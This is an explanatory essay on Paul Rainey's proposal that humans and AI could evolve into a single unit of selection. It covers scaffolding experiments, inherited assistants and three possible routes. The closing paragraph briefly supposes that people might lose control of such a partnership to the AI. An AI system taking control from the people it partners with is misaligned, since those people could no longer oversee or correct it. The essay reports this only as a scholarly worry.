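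Such transitions are hard to explain because selection can't act on pairs until the pairs reproduce, and reproduction is complex enough to need explaining too. Rainey proposes that the surroundings can provide a means of reproduction at first, which he calls *scaffolding*. He illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers put mixtures of the two into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 mixtures closest to an equal balance, which looked yellow, and used each to start two new wells.

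Green bacteria grow slightly faster. When the researchers chose wells at random, green had taken over everywhere after 35 rounds, but when they chose by colour, the mixtures stayed yellow. As with Muir's cages, selection between groups overcame selection within them.

Researchers moved the bacteria from well to well throughout, so the bacteria didn't reproduce as groups without help. Rainey expects that longer selection would favour bacteria that kept the balance themselves, for example by sticking together, and that the groups could then do without the wells. He relies on mathematical models for that step, which the experiment doesn't test.

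### AI that children inherit

Rainey thinks human laws and customs could be the scaffold for a pairing of people with AI. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. AI devices vary too, because each adapts to its user, but they don't reproduce. A government could change that by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy what their devices had learned onto a new one for each child. Families already do something similar when they hand down phones with the apps and subscriptions still installed.

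Each person and device would then form a pair that resembled the parental pair. If some pairs had more children than others because of how person and device worked together, the pairs would meet Lewontin's conditions. At first the device would depend on the person but not the reverse. Rainey expects selection to make people more dependent on their devices over the generations, until the pairs stayed together without the law.

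Suppose half of all families use assistant X and have 2.2 children on average, while the rest use assistant Y and have 2. If children inherit their parents' assistant, X's share rises from 50% to 2.2 ÷ 4.2, or 52.4%, in one generation. After ten generations, or roughly 250 to 300 years, it reaches 72%. If every child instead gets the latest model on sale, the families who used X still have more children, but this doesn't increase X's share.

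Present systems are much closer to the second case, because developers replace their models many times in a human generation. A child might inherit her parents' saved conversations and settings, but they would be used with a different model. As with borrowing between developers, selection on family lines weakens when traits come from the general market instead of the parents. If nine-tenths of an assistant's behavior comes from the company's current model, X's gain in the first generation shrinks from 2.4 percentage points to about 0.24.

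Rainey's argument may also apply to too many things. Parents pass on languages, religions and family businesses, some of which affect how many children people have, yet biologists don't usually call a person and their religion one individual. Rainey considers a similar objection about hammers, which people also make, hand down and depend on. He accepts that the same reasoning could cover other objects, but thinks AI is different because it learns from its user and responds at once, so the user and the AI can adapt to each other. That could make dependence grow faster, but it doesn't make parents pass AI on to their children any more reliably.

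The people who design the rule would have a lot of power. Rainey worries that a state or a religious group could pursue its own goals by adding algorithms that steered every family's behaviour. The process would then be a breeding programme that included people.

To show that selection was acting on human–AI pairs, researchers would need to follow families over several generations. They would have to find that children's assistants stayed more like their parents' than like other people's, and that differences between assistants affected how many children their users had. Rich parents may buy better assistants and also differ from poor parents in family size, so comparing siblings who had inherited different assistants would be more convincing than comparing families. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so no such evidence could exist yet.

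### One system for everyone

In a 2025 opinion piece for *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, considered a different arrangement. In a passage reproduced in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025), they imagine a worldwide AI system that doesn't replicate but works as a unit and probably modifies its own code. In this scenario, people and the system shape each other until selection acts on the two together.

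Rainey and Hochberg write that AI could become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual" (quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025). The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see. AI already influences whom people marry, what jobs they get and how they learn. People also rely on AI for memory and decisions, which may make it harder for them to manage without it. In one possible future, people would supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

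These signs are evidence that people depend on AI, but people also depend on electricity, and dependence alone doesn't create a new unit of selection. Selection also requires more than one unit, and humanity plus a single worldwide AI system would be the only one. Bownds suggests that cultures might merge with different AI systems and compete, which would provide variation for selection to act on. But Rainey had pointed out in 2023 that human societies don't leave offspring societies as beehives do, although one society may expand and replace another.

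### Three routes and what each would produce

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is more careful about reproduction. "Autogenic" means that the new partner comes from within a lineage instead of joining it from outside, as AI comes from people. Living things do sometimes produce separate lineages in this way. A tumour that spreads between dogs began as one dog's own cells, and now evolves as a parasite with a family tree of its own. Rainey distinguishes three routes by which AI might combine with people:

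| Route | What the AI does | Does the human–AI unit reproduce? | Nearest present case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lasting infrastructure | Persists and improves through updates, without offspring | No. It only alters selection on people | Large language models |
| 2. Replicating partners | Reproduces and evolves by itself, then becomes tied to people | Yes, if the two come to reproduce together | Tiny replicators like Hintze's, with no human partner |
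| 3. Inherited AI | Passes from parents to children as part of their upbringing | Yes, once the inheritance is reliable | Phones and settings that families hand down |

Rainey puts present language models on the first route because they don't reproduce independently. That description fits ChatGPT as a service better than open models, which have thousands of fine-tuned descendants. But people make those descendants, so open models aren't on the second route either.

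The first route could still change human evolution. If an AI system influenced who had children, people with some inherited traits would leave more descendants than before. This would not create a new individual, just as farming changed human genes without merging farmers and their crops into one organism. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only if they are partnered with a particular AI system. Selection would then depend on the partnership, although only the human would reproduce.

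He thinks businesses might make the transition too, although they rarely have offspring now. If a company put its routines, training and decision-making into an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new place and recruit new staff around it, creating a daughter company that resembled its parent. Market competition could then favour the business–AI units that left the most daughters. Staff who complied with the AI's routines would be more likely to keep their jobs.

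This could happen much faster than selection among families, because a company can open a branch in months. Franchise chains already copy their routines into new restaurants, but head office usually decides where to open the next one. Daughter companies would be evidence of a new kind of individual if they founded daughters of their own, kept the inherited differences, and succeeded or failed because of them. Rainey offers no examples, and the institute's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that his paper doesn't predict that such a transition will happen.

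A person and an AI system could also become one unit of selection without becoming one mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) describes five levels of closeness between them. At the second level, which is common today, the AI helps the person find and organise information. At the third, which Shi thinks is emerging, they settle into routines in which each one's next step depends on the other's. At the fourth, which Shi thinks is possible with some agents, shared records link their future behaviour to their shared past.

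The fifth would require something like a shared memory that both partners kept up to date and used for many purposes. One test would be whether a person's recollections changed the AI's record, and whether that record then changed what the person later remembered or concluded. Nobody has established this for any present system. A navigation app may remain an outside aid even if someone can't do without it.

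Individuals that become parts of a larger one usually lose some independence. Hochberg calls such a change neither abnormal "nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life. Rainey is more worried. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus, and he sees no guarantee that people would keep control of a partnership just because they started it. Mitochondria have nevertheless multiplied enormously and are found in nearly every plant and animal cell. People in such a partnership might also multiply without being better off.
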